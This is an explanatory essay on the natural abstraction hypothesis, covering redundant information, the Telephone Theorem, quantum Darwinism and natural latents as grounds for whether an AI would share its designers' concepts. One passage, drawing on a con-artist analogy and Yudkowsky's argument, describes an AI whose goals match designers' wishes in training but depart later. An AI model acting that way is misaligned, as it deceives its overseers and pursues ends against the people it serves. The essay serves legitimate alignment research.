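# Whether human concepts are redundantly encoded in the environment, so that an AI will share them with its designers

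## What is the argument, and where does it come from?

The natural abstraction hypothesis is the claim that the world has compact summaries which many kinds of mind, including human minds, will learn to use. If it is true, an AI that nobody had taught to think in human terms would arrive at many human concepts by itself. This possibility interests researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people want. Some of them also argue that, because people are part of the world, an AI that learns the world's compact summaries should learn summaries of people too, perhaps even of what people value.

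An AI trained to predict the next few seconds of video from a camera above a city street needs some stand-in for gravity to predict how a dropped cup will fall. But most of the movement in the video depends on what people want or have noticed. For example, a woman at the kerb sees a bus and waits, or a man stops, pats his pockets and turns back. An AI that modelled mechanics perfectly but had no account of pedestrians would get most of this movement wrong, so training for prediction pushes it towards some account of pedestrians. Whether that account would resemble a human one is an open question.

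An AI's world model is whatever inside it lets it predict its observations. In a neural network, the world model consists of learned numbers and need not contain anything resembling a map or a sentence. A concept, which the alignment literature usually calls an abstraction, is a summary of part of the world that keeps some information and discards the rest. The concept "pedestrian" keeps a person's position, heading and perhaps whether they have seen the bus, but discards the weave of their coat. Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023), in *Natural Abstractions*, give the example of a computer chip. Nobody can track all its electrons, but an engineer who tracks only the voltages at various points can predict its behaviour nearly as well. For most purposes, she can ignore the voltages too and treat the chip as an idealised logical circuit.

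A mind's ontology is the set of concepts it uses to describe the world. People normally learn each other's ontologies by asking. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts* (2024) points out that asking works only if the other person is honest, has a language, and already roughly shares the questioner's ontology. Whether an AI would meet the last condition is in dispute.

The dispute matters because people state their wishes in concepts. John Wentworth, the independent researcher behind most of the work on the hypothesis, said on the podcast AXRP that he cares about things like windows and trees and not so much about quantum field fluctuations (*Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, 2022). The instruction "Keep the pedestrians safe" is useless to a system that has nothing corresponding to a pedestrian. In *Concept Alignment*, Rane, Bruna, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) conclude that people and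 AI systems must align their concepts before anyone can attempt to align their values.

### The four premises

1. The world encodes some information redundantly, meaning that many separate parts of it each carry that information. Most information it does not encode in this way.
2. Capable learners represent the redundantly encoded information in usable form.
3. Human concepts summarise that information.
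4. People are part of the environment, so the world encodes facts about people in the same way.

The conclusion is that a capable AI will have roughly the concepts its designers have, their concepts about people included.

A turning gear illustrates premise 1. You can work out how fast the whole gear is turning from the average motion of the atoms in one small patch and the patch's distance from the axle. Any other patch would give you the same answer, but you can't work out the velocity of one particular atom from a distant patch. Information theory makes this distinction exact. The physical reason for it is that things interact only with their neighbours, so information reaches distant places through many steps, and noise along the way destroys most of it.

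Premise 2 rests on the idea that a learner with limited memory does best to store information that is useful for almost any goal. In an example from Chan and colleagues, a mouse running from a cat has no use for the movement of each hair on the cat, because the effects of those movements fade before they make any difference the mouse could predict. The cat's position and direction do matter to the mouse, and would matter to almost any creature in the room, whatever its goal.

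Premise 3 is about people, and it could fail even if the other premises hold, because the world might have excellent compact summaries that human language misses. Wentworth's argument for the premise starts from babies, who learn what "apple" refers to after one or two examples. By his rough count for AXRP, a learner searching by brute force through every possible rule for sorting one-megabyte images into apples and non-apples would need something like 2<sup>1,000,000</sup> labelled pictures. So the baby must already have a short list of the sorts of thing that get names, and natural abstractions would explain where the list comes from. The inference that babies have such a list is hard to fault, but the explanation of its origin is weaker. Babies share a brain design with the adults who teach them, and that alone might supply the list, so agreement among humans is poor evidence about minds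 in general.

Premise 4 is easy to accept for facts like the woman's intention to wait for the bus, but much less easy for facts like her views on inheritance tax. Her intention shows in her gaze, her stance, the driver's failure to brake and the people stopping behind her, and an observer could recover it from any of these. Her views on the tax show in none of them. They leave traces elsewhere, in how she votes and what she says to her sister, but those traces are fainter and harder to disentangle. What people value seems more like her views on the tax than her intention to wait.

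The four premises also don't establish that two minds with the same information will divide it into the same concepts. For example, a gear's rotation speed and temperature are both redundantly encoded, but a mind could in principle track some weighted mixture of the two and never represent either alone. Chan and colleagues therefore list as a separate claim that the concepts most minds use form a roughly discrete set, which includes speed and temperature but not their mixtures. No theorem supported that claim when they wrote. For the argument to rule out such mixtures, "usable" in premise 2 has to mean a form in which people could recognise their own concept, not just one that serves the AI's predictions.

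### How the argument took shape

Kaj Sotala made an early version of the argument in a 2015 workshop paper, whose abstract the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published. He reviewed evidence that the human brain forms its concepts by a fairly limited set of rules, and suggested that an AI built on similar rules might form similar concepts. This would require engineers to copy something about the brain. A few months later, in *Concept Safety*, Sotala (2015) discussed the bolder possibility that there is one best way to organise a given kind of data for a given task, and that it will emerge by itself. An AI and a human could then end up with the same concepts by quite different mechanisms. Like this second proposal, the later argument explains shared concepts by the data rather than the learner.

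Wentworth (2020) extended the idea to values in *Alignment By Default*. He claimed that any model of the real world with enough general predictive power must contain a model of human values, because it has to predict people, and human values reside in people. He added that this is a weak sense of "contain". A simulation of every molecule in a forest contains the trees, but nothing in it marks which molecules belong to them. Real neural networks do better than the simulation. Several kinds of network, trained only to predict, have a single neuron or a simple direction in their internal activity that responds to trees. His explanation is that "tree" summarises the information about those molecules that matters far away, and that a system without room to represent every molecule will be pushed to use such summaries.

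One objection is that evolution assembled human values haphazardly, from whatever rules of thumb once helped people to reproduce, so there is no reason to expect them to summarize anything neatly. Wentworth replied that evolution also assembled trees haphazardly, yet "tree" is a good concept. This reply works for "human" but is less convincing for "human values", which he treated as a property of humans, much as branching patterns are a property of trees. He put the chance that a broad class of predictive systems would represent human values simply at about 70%.

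The three-part hypothesis came the next year. Wentworth (2021), in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, divided it as follows:

- Abstractability: for most physical systems, a summary far smaller than the system holds all the information that matters far away. For a box of bouncing balls the summary is the total energy, the number of balls and the volume of the box, and chaos erases the rest.
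- Human-compatibility: these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language.
- Convergence: a wide variety of minds learn and use approximately the same summaries.

Abstractability corresponds to premise 1, convergence to premise 2 and human-compatibility to premise 3. Premise 4 is absent and has to come from the 2020 argument. Wentworth described abstractability and human-compatibility as empirical claims and convergence as a mostly mathematical one, and said that the tools to test them did not yet exist. In the 2022 interview he conceded that he had not yet worked out mathematically which agents would converge, and that some human concepts may not match the natural boundaries. His theorems at that point covered how information travels through the world, which is the basis of premise 1, and he had no theorem for premise 2.

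The bluntest denial came the same year, in Eliezer Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a numbered list of reasons to expect advanced AI to end in catastrophe. Yudkowsky, MIRI's best-known researcher, wrote that an AI does not build its thoughts from the concepts people use and is "utterly alien on a staggering scale". His example was GPT-3, a language model trained on text that people wrote. That item contains little argument for the claim. Nobody could read GPT-3's internal numbers, which made it uncertain what concepts it had but was not evidence that they were alien. He argued more substantially in the previous item that words are only a trace of human thought, so the training data of a system that imitates them leaves out most of what produced them. By 2024 he thought the largest differences were in reflective concepts such as "easy to understand", whose boundaries depend on the mind that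 uses them.

Chan and colleagues then split the hypothesis into the Universality Hypothesis, that many minds learn similar abstractions, and the Redundant Information Hypothesis, that redundant information is the right mathematical description of those abstractions. Either could be true without the other. Minds might converge for other reasons, such as similar training, and redundancy might be widespread while different minds learn different parts of the redundant information. Most of premise 1 falls under the Redundant Information Hypothesis, and premises 2 and 3 fall largely under the Universality Hypothesis. Their universality claim is about what general-purpose minds can learn, since someone who has never seen snow lacks the concept but picks it up from very few examples. It also allows for an AI with concepts too detailed for a human brain. Their key claims do not include premise 4,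 that human values are themselves natural abstractions. They describe that as something that would hold in an especially fortunate world.

*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, from May 2026, proposes a weaker rival view, that concepts converge among learners with similar data and similar pressures, much as sharks and dolphins evolved similar bodies because both had to move fast through water. A change of architecture or training could then undo the agreement. On this view, aliens who shared only our physics would discover arithmetic and geometry, but would probably acquire the concepts of apples, chairs, money and promises only after studying Earth or training on human data. *An Ontology of Representations* raises a similar doubt about present-day AI systems, proposing that they converge on the human-scale world as filtered by human instruments and theories. If either paper is right, a language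 model that has the concept of a promise is weak evidence for premise 1, because it learned from text that people wrote.

### What it means to share a concept

The word "share" is ambiguous, just as Wentworth's forest contains the trees in one sense but not in another. The word has three meanings, and much of the disagreement comes from switching between them.

The information may simply be present in the AI's world model. A simulator that tracked every molecule on the street would predict what the woman at the kerb does, and it would contain her intentions and values in the same way her body does. Premises 1 and 4 bear on whether the information is present. Premise 4 includes facts about people among the things to predict. Premise 1 determines which of those facts a real AI could gather, given that its camera records only a few scattered surfaces and no individual molecules.

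The information may also be present in simple form, so that a person or another program could find and use it without an enormous amount of computation. The network with a tree neuron meets this condition, but the molecular simulator does not. Premise 2 bears on simple form because a learner with limited memory has to compress what it represents, and premise 3 does because the compressed version has to match concepts people already use. Information can be present without being in simple form. Chan and colleagues give the example of a one-way permutation, a function from cryptography that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse, even though its output contains all the information in its input.

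Yudkowsky's position makes sense only given this distinction. Elsewhere in his list, in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, he grants that there is "something like a single answer" to what the environment is really like, and that training pushes a system towards it because the system is corrected when its predictions are wrong. He thereby concedes most of what is needed to establish presence. An AI could still have utterly alien concepts, but only if it can predict people well using concepts that no simple translation connects to theirs. So he and Wentworth disagree chiefly about premises 2 and 3.

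Lastly, the AI's goals may be stated in terms of the concept, such as keeping pedestrians safe, with "pedestrian" and "safe" meaning what its designers meant. None of the four premises supports this. A con artist, for example, has an excellent model of what his victims want, in terms they would recognise, and uses it for his own ends. Yudkowsky expects the same problem with AI because failed predictions correct false beliefs, while nothing comparable corrects a goal that matches the designers' wishes in training and departs from them later. Those who hope to make use of shared concepts accept that a further step is necessary. *Convergence of abstractions* describes this step as building a relatively simple optimiser around a world model and pointing it at the part that represents human values, and calls this "far from a sufficient plan" for safe superintelligence.

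## What does it mean for information to be redundantly encoded in the world?

You can learn a turning gear's speed from many places, but the velocity of one particular atom from only one or two. Heat makes the atoms jiggle in every direction, but over a large enough patch the jiggles cancel out and leave the atoms' shared motion. To check whether the world in general is like this, as premise 1 claims, we need a way to measure how much we can learn about one part of the world from another.

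### Entropy and mutual information

The entropy of a variable measures how uncertain you are about its value before you look. If each possible value *x* has probability *p*(*x*), the entropy in bits is

*H*(*X*) = −Σ *p*(*x*) log<sub>2</sub> *p*(*x*)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and ten separate fair coins have 10 bits between them. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has only 0.47 bits, because you could usually guess the result.

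Mutual information measures how much you learn about one variable by looking at another:

*I*(*X*;*Y*) = *H*(*X*) + *H*(*Y*) − *H*(*X*,*Y*)

Here *H*(*X*,*Y*) is the entropy of *X* and *Y* together. Suppose someone flips a fair coin and writes down the result. The coin and the note each have 1 bit of entropy, but the pair has only 1 bit, because anyone who has read the note knows how the coin landed. The coin and the note therefore share 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit. If the writer makes a mistake one time in ten, the pair has 1.47 bits and the shared information drops to 0.53 bits.

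Mutual information counts what is present, however hard it would be to extract.

### The resampling definition

Mutual information compares two things, whereas redundancy involves many. Wentworth (2022), in *Abstractions as Redundant Information*, proposed a definition based on what you could still work out after losing any one part of a system. It has four steps:

1. Describe the system as a set of variables with a joint probability distribution, and note the value of each variable.
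2. Pick one variable at random, discard its value, and draw a new value from its distribution given the current values of all the others.
3. Repeat step 2 a great many times.
4. Measure the mutual information between the final values and the original ones.

Only redundant information survives this procedure, which statisticians call Gibbs sampling. They use it for the opposite purpose. They want the system's state to quickly become independent of its starting point, and redundant information slows this down.

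Suppose ten cards each have ten binary digits. One fair coin flip decides the first digit of every card, so that digit is the same on all ten. A separate flip decides each of the other digits. Each card has 10 bits of entropy, but the ten cards together have 91, 1 for the shared digit and 90 for the others.

If you now discard the first card and redraw it, its first digit comes back unchanged because the other nine cards fix it. Those cards carry no information about its other nine digits, so new coin flips set them. The same happens to every card you redraw, and if you pick cards at random, it takes about 29 picks on average to redraw them all. By then all 90 private digits have been replaced and the shared digit is unchanged, so 1 of the original 91 bits survives.

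In the gear example, the variables are patches of metal. If you discard what you know about one patch and redraw it based on the others, it still turns with them, because they determine the gear's speed. Its individual jiggles are new.

The digit on the cards survives indefinitely only because every copy of it is perfect. In the example of the coin and the careless writer, each redraw has a 10% chance of error. If we repeatedly redraw the coin from the note and then the note from the coin, after five rounds the coin matches its original face only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

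Many imperfect copies slow this loss but don't stop it. Wentworth's example is a stick that several people measure. Suppose there are 10,000 measurements, each with a typical error of 1 mm, and you repeatedly redraw the length given the measurements, then the measurements given the length. Each redraw moves the average by about 0.01 mm, so after a hundred rounds it drifts by roughly 0.14 mm. With only four measurements, it would drift by about 7 mm.

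In a finite system with any error in the copies, no information survives forever. Wentworth avoided this result by assuming infinitely many variables, but then whether information survives depends on which grows faster, the number of variables or the number of redraws. He wrote that he was mostly ignoring the problem in the hope that a mathematician would resolve it, and a year later Chan and colleagues reported in *Natural Abstractions* that none had. For real systems, it makes more sense to treat redundancy as a matter of degree and ask how long a piece of information lasts.

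Redrawing is a calculation that uses an observer's probabilities, not a physical change to the gear. Leon Lang objected in a comment on *Abstractions as Redundant Information* that redundant information would then depend on the observer, which seems to undermine the hope of finding natural concepts. The objection is weak when observers predict the gear equally well, since they assign nearly the same probabilities and would get nearly the same answer. It is stronger for an AI whose sensors detect very different things from human eyes and ears.

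### Why redraw several variables at once?

Redrawing one variable at a time is a weak test of redundancy, because anything with two copies passes. Suppose the first two cards also happen to share their second digit. That digit survives, since whenever you discard one card the other restores it, even though two cards out of ten are hardly "many places". If you redraw two cards at a time, you will eventually discard both and lose the digit, while the digit common to all ten cards remains on the other eight. In general, a perfectly copied digit survives the redrawing of *k* cards at a time only if more than *k* cards carry it.

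The appendix to *Natural Abstractions*, *Overview of John's writing on natural abstractions*, gives the extreme case of a system that contains every variable twice. Redrawing one variable at a time loses no information, so all of the system's information counts as redundant. Real matter is also redundant, though less so. In a metal gear, an atom's position limits where its neighbours can be, so neighbouring atoms share information throughout the gear, but nobody would expect each pair to yield a concept.

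Choosing *k* is difficult. A low value fails to exclude these local couplings, while redrawing all the cards at once would erase everything, including the digit they all share. No one has offered a principled way to choose a number in between.

### The Telephone Theorem

The resampling definition identifies redundant information but doesn't explain why there should be so little of it. To explain this, Wentworth argued in *The Telephone Theorem* (2021) that information reaches distant parts of the world the way a whispered message passes down a line of people in the children's game of telephone, and that in the long run each piece is either conserved or lost.

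Call the original message *M*<sub>1</sub> and the message at the *n*th person *M*<sub>n</sub>. Each person hears only the whisper just before theirs, which makes the line what mathematicians call a Markov chain. The proof idea is as follows:

- The mutual information between *M*<sub>1</sub> and *M*<sub>n</sub> can never rise along the line, because nobody can recover what an earlier person garbled.
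- It can't fall below zero either.
- A quantity that never rises and has a floor must level off.
- Once it has levelled off, each person passes on almost everything they received about the original.
- Perfect conservation requires some feature of the message to be equal on both sides of each step, so that *f*<sub>n</sub>(*M*<sub>n</sub>) = *f*<sub>n+1</sub>(*M*<sub>n+1</sub>). For example, the length of the message may survive when its words don't.

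Suppose the message whispered down the line is two random binary digits, and each person repeats the first digit perfectly but gets the second wrong one time in ten. The original message contains 2 bits of information. After one whisper, 1.53 bits remain. After ten, 1.01 bits remain, almost all of it from the first digit, which survives any number of whispers.

Making many noisy copies of a thing can preserve information that a single line of noisy copies would lose, which is an exception to the rule that lasting information needs an exact match. Suppose someone cuts two pieces of string to the length of a third, with a small random error in each, and throws the original away. They then cut two copies of each copy, and so on. No string matches its parent exactly. But each generation has twice as many strings as the last, so the errors in its average length increasingly cancel, and the average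 changes less and less. After any number of generations, the strings together are about as informative as one direct measurement of the original.

The theorem also links distance to redundancy. We can divide the gear into nested layers of metal around one spot. Information that travels outward through all the layers must be readable from each of them, so if you resample one layer, the others restore the information. Information that reaches far away should therefore be part of what survives resampling. Chan and colleagues find this plausible but have only a sketch of a proof. Wentworth originally used another theorem to argue for the stronger claim that distant parts of a system are independent once you know what resampling conserves. He has since told Chan and colleagues that the proof of that other theorem was wrong.

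### Why is most information not redundant?

The Telephone Theorem puts no limit on how large the conserved summary is, as noted in the appendix. It would hold even in a world where everything was redundant. A line of people who repeated every word perfectly would satisfy it, with the whole message as the conserved feature. Wentworth wrote in 2022 that abstractability, the claim that a small summary holds all the information that matters far away, was "basically proven". Chan and colleagues disagreed because the theorems don't show that the summary is small. I think they are clearly right.

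The argument that most information is lost comes from physics. Information about an atom's motion has to pass through many other atoms to cross the gear, and each of them also responds to neighbours that nobody is tracking, which adds noise at every step. Chaos speeds up the loss because it makes small differences grow quickly. If a difference doubled at each collision between gas molecules, fifty collisions would multiply it by about 10<sup>15</sup>, and inferring the early motion from the later motion would require knowing everything else to about one part in 10<sup>15</sup>. In classical physics, the complete state of the gas still determines its past, but the information is spread across so many molecules that no small region contains a usable amount of it.

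This doesn't happen to the gear's speed because the metal is rigid. If one patch lagged behind, its neighbours would pull it forward, so the parts of the gear keep each other turning at the same rate. Nothing similar preserves the jiggling of an individual atom.

These reasons are good, but we can't tell from them how small the surviving summary is in any given system. *Abstraction = Information at a Distance*, a set of slides for a talk at the Topos Institute, presents small summaries as an empirical finding and notes that science could hardly work without them. For one system, the slides list the singular values of a covariance, which measure how much of the statistical connection lies along each of several independent directions. The first is about 598,000, the second 121 and the third 0.19, so a single number would capture nearly all of the connection. This is only one example, and we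 still need to measure how often ordinary surroundings behave this way.

### Quantum Darwinism

Physicists became interested in redundancy for a different reason. In quantum mechanics, measuring a system generally disturbs it, so it is puzzling that everyone in a room can look at a cup and agree where it is. Quantum Darwinism, a theory that the physicist Wojciech Zurek developed, attributes this agreement to the environment between them and the cup. They catch light that has bounced off the cup instead of measuring it directly. The light carries many copies of certain facts about the cup, such as its position, so each person can work out the same facts from a different small share of the light.

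The theory also includes a way to count copies. In *Redundancy of einselected information in quantum Darwinism*, Zwolak and Zurek (2017) divide the environment into small pieces and ask how many an observer needs, on average, to learn all but a fraction δ of the information about the system's state. The redundancy is the total number of pieces divided by that number.

A real environment is full of light and air that never touched the cup, and Zwolak and Zurek studied whether this irrelevant material would ruin the redundancy. In their simplest model, *G* pieces of the environment each hold a perfect record of the same bit, and a much larger number hold nothing. The redundancy is about *G* / ln(1/δ), regardless of how many pieces are blank. With 1,000 records among a million blanks and δ at 1%, that is about 217, compared with 1,000 if the observer could pick out the records. With so many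 blanks, though, an observer who can't tell the pieces apart must collect about 4,600 of them to be reasonably sure of getting a record.

This is good support for premise 1 as it applies to physical facts. It describes a mechanism that copies the states of objects into their surroundings, and shows that observers can agree on those states without consulting each other. Because it allows for a small shortfall δ, it also applies to finite systems with imperfect copies.

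But the calculation begins with a "system of interest" that the physicist has already chosen. It explains how observers who have all decided to ask about the cup agree on where it is, but not why they should treat those atoms as one object and leave out the saucer, or why they should group this cup with others of different shapes. Light also carries copies of the position of the cup's left half, though no language I know of has a common word for that half. Redundancy makes a concept available to many observers, but it does the same for far more concepts than anyone uses.

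### Does the answer depend on how you divide the world?

Every definition so far starts with a list of variables, and changing the list can change what counts as redundant. *Natural Abstractions* illustrates this with the positions of two particles on a line. Half the time both are close to +1, and half the time both are close to −1. On a graph with one particle's position on each axis, the probability forms two narrow blobs, at (1,1) and (−1,−1). If each blob is a round Gaussian, the two positions share about 1 bit of information, because you can work out from either one which blob the pair is in, and so roughly where the other particle is.

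We can also describe the same particles by the sum and the difference of their positions. The sum is near +2 or −2, depending on the blob, while the difference is near 0 for both blobs. These two variables share no information, and only the sum carries the bit that identifies the blob. If you discard the sum and redraw it given the difference, you get a value near +2 or −2 by chance, so you lose that bit.

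Both descriptions are legitimate. Physicists often describe a pair of particles by their centre of mass and the distance between them, which amounts to using the sum and the difference. So whether this system contains redundant information depends on which variables someone chooses.

The obvious reply is that physics determines the right division. Things interact with what is near them, so it makes sense to divide the world into regions of space. Cameras and eyes also receive the world in roughly this form. The sum of two distant particles' positions combines information from separate places, so an observer would have to calculate it from two observations. I find this reply fairly convincing for gears and cups. It rules out the most arbitrary descriptions, and an AI with cameras would have reason to start from roughly the same division we do.

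It still leaves open how large the patches should be. *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* gives the example of 1,000 rolls of a die that may be biased. You can learn hardly anything about the bias from one roll. If you group the same rolls into two sets of 500, you can estimate the bias well from either set, so the bias becomes redundant information.

The standard account of the gear has the same problem. Wentworth imagines patches of about a hundred atoms. At room temperature, an iron atom's thermal velocity in any one direction is typically around 200 metres per second. Averaging over a hundred atoms reduces the error to about 20 metres per second, which is faster than the rim of many gears, so you could learn very little about the gear's speed from a snapshot of such a patch. A speck of iron a tenth of a millimetre across contains nearly 10<sup>17</sup> atoms, which reduces the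 error to less than a millionth of a metre per second. The claim that any patch reveals the gear's speed is therefore true of specks visible with a magnifying glass, but not of patches at the scale of atoms.

The objection is harder to answer for kinds of thing. Wentworth also wants to explain the concept "pencil" by the fact that each pencil carries information about what pencils are usually made of. If the variables are pencils and you redraw them one at a time, they will still have graphite cores. But Lang asked where those variables came from, since someone who lists the pencils in the world has already used the concept. Dividing the world by place doesn't solve this, because pencils are in different places and most patches of space have no pencil in them. To avoid circularity, the theory would have to start from the patches and show how pencils emerge.

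### Useful concepts and infinite distance

The Telephone Theorem describes the limit of infinite distance, but people use concepts at much shorter distances. The gear's speed matters to a mechanic standing a few feet away. In another galaxy, as Chan and colleagues point out, noise has erased all information about it, and by the heat death of the universe it will have made no difference to anything. Taken literally, the theorem therefore excludes the gear's speed along with the velocities of the atoms.

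The theorem might still be useful if information disappears in stages. Information about the jiggling of one atom in the gear fades within a short distance of the atom. Information about the gear's speed is available throughout the metal and in the light that crosses the workshop, and fades only much further out. A graph of the surviving information against distance would drop steeply, run almost flat for a while and drop again. The appendix suggests looking for concepts on these flat stretches, which it calls plateaus.

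It also sketches an argument that plateaus must exist. If something we want to predict has 10 bits of entropy and 1,000 variables carry information about it, we can remove the variables one at a time, always choosing the one whose removal loses the most information. The total loss can't exceed 10 bits, so at least one of the 1,000 removals must lose 0.01 bits or less. At that point, the remaining variables are nearly redundant, because removing any one of them would lose at most 0.01 bits.

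This argument guarantees a plateau as variables are removed, but the plateau could be at zero. If a single variable held all 10 bits, removing it first would lose all the information, and removing the other 999 would lose nothing more. The plateau would then contain no information for a concept to summarise. To support premise 1, someone would have to show that real systems have plateaus well above zero, which this argument can't do.

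Wentworth's later work replaces the infinite limit with the natural latent, whose definition tolerates small errors. *Natural Latents* describes the handling of approximation as a major piece that had been missing. This repairs the mathematics, but whether the world has well-separated plateaus is an empirical question. If information instead fades smoothly with distance, no obvious point separates detail from summary, and two minds that cared about different distances could keep different summaries of the same gear.

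## When can two minds with different models translate each other's concepts?

Two people can agree on every prediction and still explain those predictions with concepts that don't match. Suppose someone is about to flip a coin twice. Alice thinks the coin lands heads either 30% or 70% of the time, and considers the two equally likely. Bob thinks there is an 84% chance that the coin is fair, an 8% chance that it has two heads and an 8% chance that it has two tails. Both give a 29% chance to two heads, 29% to two tails and 42% to one of each. No result of the two flips could favour either model over the other, but nothing in Bob's model corresponds to Alice's two kinds of coin.

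The philosopher W. V. O. Quine made this kind of indeterminacy famous. A form of it occurs in statistical factor models, which explain observations such as test scores by hidden traits. *Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and its Implications for Data Representation* (Peeters, 2026) is about this statistical form. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and David Lorell, 2025) gives conditions under which such indeterminacy can't arise.

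### Mediation and redundancy

Alice's and Bob's kinds of coin are latent variables, quantities that they don't observe directly but use to explain what they do observe. Temperature is another. Take two well-separated chunks of gas in a container that has settled to a single temperature. Let *X*<sub>1</sub> be the positions and velocities of all the molecules in one chunk, and *X*<sub>2</sub> those in the other. If you don't know the temperature, looking at one chunk tells you something about the other, because fast molecules here make fast molecules there more likely. The temperature, Λ, accounts for this connection and meets two conditions:

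- Mediation: once you know Λ, *X*<sub>1</sub> tells you nothing more about *X*<sub>2</sub>. In symbols, *P*(*X*<sub>1</sub>,*X*<sub>2</sub>|Λ) = *P*(*X*<sub>1</sub>|Λ) *P*(*X*<sub>2</sub>|Λ), or equivalently *I*(*X*<sub>1</sub>;*X*<sub>2</sub>|Λ) = 0. Chaos has erased any other link between the chunks.
- Redundancy: each chunk alone is enough to work out Λ. In symbols, *H*(Λ|*X*<sub>1</sub>) = 0 and *H*(Λ|*X*<sub>2</sub>) = 0, where *H*(Λ|*X*<sub>1</sub>) is the average entropy left in Λ once you know *X*<sub>1</sub>.

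A latent that meets both conditions is a natural latent. The temperature is one, because it contains everything the chunks share and nothing else. "The temperature, plus the position of one molecule in the first chunk" mediates but isn't redundant, because you can't work out that molecule's position from the second chunk. "Whether the gas is above 20°C" is redundant but doesn't mediate, because you could still learn from the first chunk how far above 20°C the second one is.

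In a real gas, both conditions hold only approximately. You could use the speeds of all the molecules in a cubic millimetre of room air to work out the temperature to within a few millionths of a degree, but not exactly. The gas therefore redundantly encodes only a rounded temperature.

### The translation theorem

The theorem concerns two agents who satisfy three assumptions:

- They divide what they observe into the same two parts, *X*<sub>1</sub> and *X*<sub>2</sub>.
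- They assign the same probability to every combination of *X*<sub>1</sub> and *X*<sub>2</sub>.
- Each has a latent that mediates between *X*<sub>1</sub> and *X*<sub>2</sub>.

Bob may use any latent that fits this description. Alice can guarantee that the value of his latent determines the value of hers if and only if her latent is natural.

To see why a natural latent is enough, suppose Bob knew the value of his own latent for the gas but still couldn't tell whether the temperature was 20°C or 30°C. Because the temperature is redundantly encoded, he could learn it from the first chunk, and he would then know something new about the second chunk. But his latent mediates between the chunks, so once he knows its value, he can't learn anything new about the second chunk from the first. So his latent must already determine the temperature.

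The redundancy condition is necessary if Alice's latent is to be a function of every latent Bob might use. Bob could use *X*<sub>1</sub> itself, which mediates trivially because looking at *X*<sub>1</sub> a second time tells you nothing more about *X*<sub>2</sub>. Alice's latent must therefore be a function of *X*<sub>1</sub>. Bob could equally use *X*<sub>2</sub>, so her latent must also be a function of *X*<sub>2</sub>, as the redundancy condition requires.

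The guarantee requires Alice's latent only to be redundant. But a reader noted in the discussion of *Natural Latents* that if her latent doesn't also have to mediate, she could satisfy the guarantee with a constant, such as "this is some gas", which is a function of anything.

The translation works in only one direction. Bob's latent might be the temperature plus many details about the first chunk, which Alice couldn't recover from the temperature. If both use natural latents, each latent is a function of the other.

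The approximate version puts a limit on how uncertain someone who knows Bob's latent can be about Alice's:

*H*(Λ<sub>A</sub>|Λ<sub>B</sub>) ≤ *I*(*X*<sub>1</sub>;*X*<sub>2</sub>|Λ<sub>B</sub>) + *H*(Λ<sub>A</sub>|*X*<sub>1</sub>) + *H*(Λ<sub>A</sub>|*X*<sub>2</sub>)

The first term on the right measures how far Bob's latent falls short of mediation, and the other two measure how far Alice's falls short of redundancy. If these errors are small, Alice's latent is nearly a function of Bob's. Wentworth and Lorell prove this with diagrams, and *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* proves it in a few lines using standard entropy inequalities.

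Alice can translate Bob's latent without understanding it. She can have his model predict the second chunk of gas from his latent, then work out the temperature from the prediction as she would from real gas. If Bob can make such predictions quickly, the translation is quick too.

### A coin in two batches

Suppose a coin has a bias of either 0.3 or 0.7, with equal probability, and someone flips it in two batches of 100. Alice's latent is the bias. It mediates exactly between the batches, because once you know the bias, seeing one batch doesn't help you predict the other.

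You can guess the bias from one batch by choosing 0.7 if more than half the flips were heads, 0.3 if fewer than half were, and either at random if there was a tie. You would be wrong about once in 64,000 batches. The bias has 1 bit of entropy before the flips and about 0.00006 bits after you see a single batch. By the theorem, if someone makes the same predictions as Alice and their latent mediates exactly, knowing their latent leaves at most about 0.00013 bits of uncertainty about the bias.

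The Bob who believed the coin was probably fair no longer satisfies the assumptions, because he would assign a probability of nearly 7% to getting exactly 50 heads in the first batch, while Alice would assign it about 1 in 77,000.

If each batch is a single flip, the bias still mediates exactly, but redundancy fails. Guessing 0.7 after heads and 0.3 after tails is right only 70% of the time, and 0.88 bits of the original 1 bit of uncertainty remain. The theorem then limits the remaining uncertainty about Alice's latent to 1.76 bits, but the latent has only 1 bit to begin with. The theorem therefore no longer rules out the Bob who expects a fair coin.

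This coin is an unusually easy case because its bias is never between 0.3 and 0.7. *Natural Latents* works through a harder case, in which the bias could be anything from 0 to 1, each batch has 1,000 flips, and the redundant variable is whether the first batch has more heads or more tails. Knowing the second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about this, which is within the theorem's limit of about 0.12 bits. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from coins with a bias within about 0.03 of one half, which could easily give mostly heads in one batch and mostly tails in the next. Concepts with borderline cases should generally translate well except near the boundary.

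The only exact natural latent for either coin is a constant. Exact redundancy would require some feature of the first batch of flips to match a feature of the second with certainty, but any batch can follow any other. Most real systems have similar chance variation, so the approximate theorem is the relevant one.

### What if the predictions differ?

An AI that predicts the world better than its designers will make different predictions. The theorem allows some disagreement, because the agents only have to agree about *X*<sub>1</sub> and *X*<sub>2</sub>. These need not include everything they observe, so the agents can disagree about the rest of the world.

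But near-agreement about the two parts isn't always enough, and *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) gives a case where it fails. Suppose Alice is sure that a container holds gas at a single temperature. Bob gives this a probability of only 2<sup>−50</sup>, and otherwise expects a partition with unrelated temperatures on either side. If Alice is right, Bob's predictions are worse than hers by at most 50 bits in total, which is tiny compared with the information in the gas molecules. Yet under Bob's probabilities, the temperature on one side gives almost no information about the temperature on the other, so Alice's latent isn't redundant for him.

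In the comments on *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, a reader doubted that two agents trained on somewhat different data would differ in this way. This is a fair doubt about how common the problem is, since Alice and Bob hold very different beliefs about the container. But the guarantee still fails, because an AI and its designers could score nearly the same on a prediction test and still be in Alice and Bob's position.

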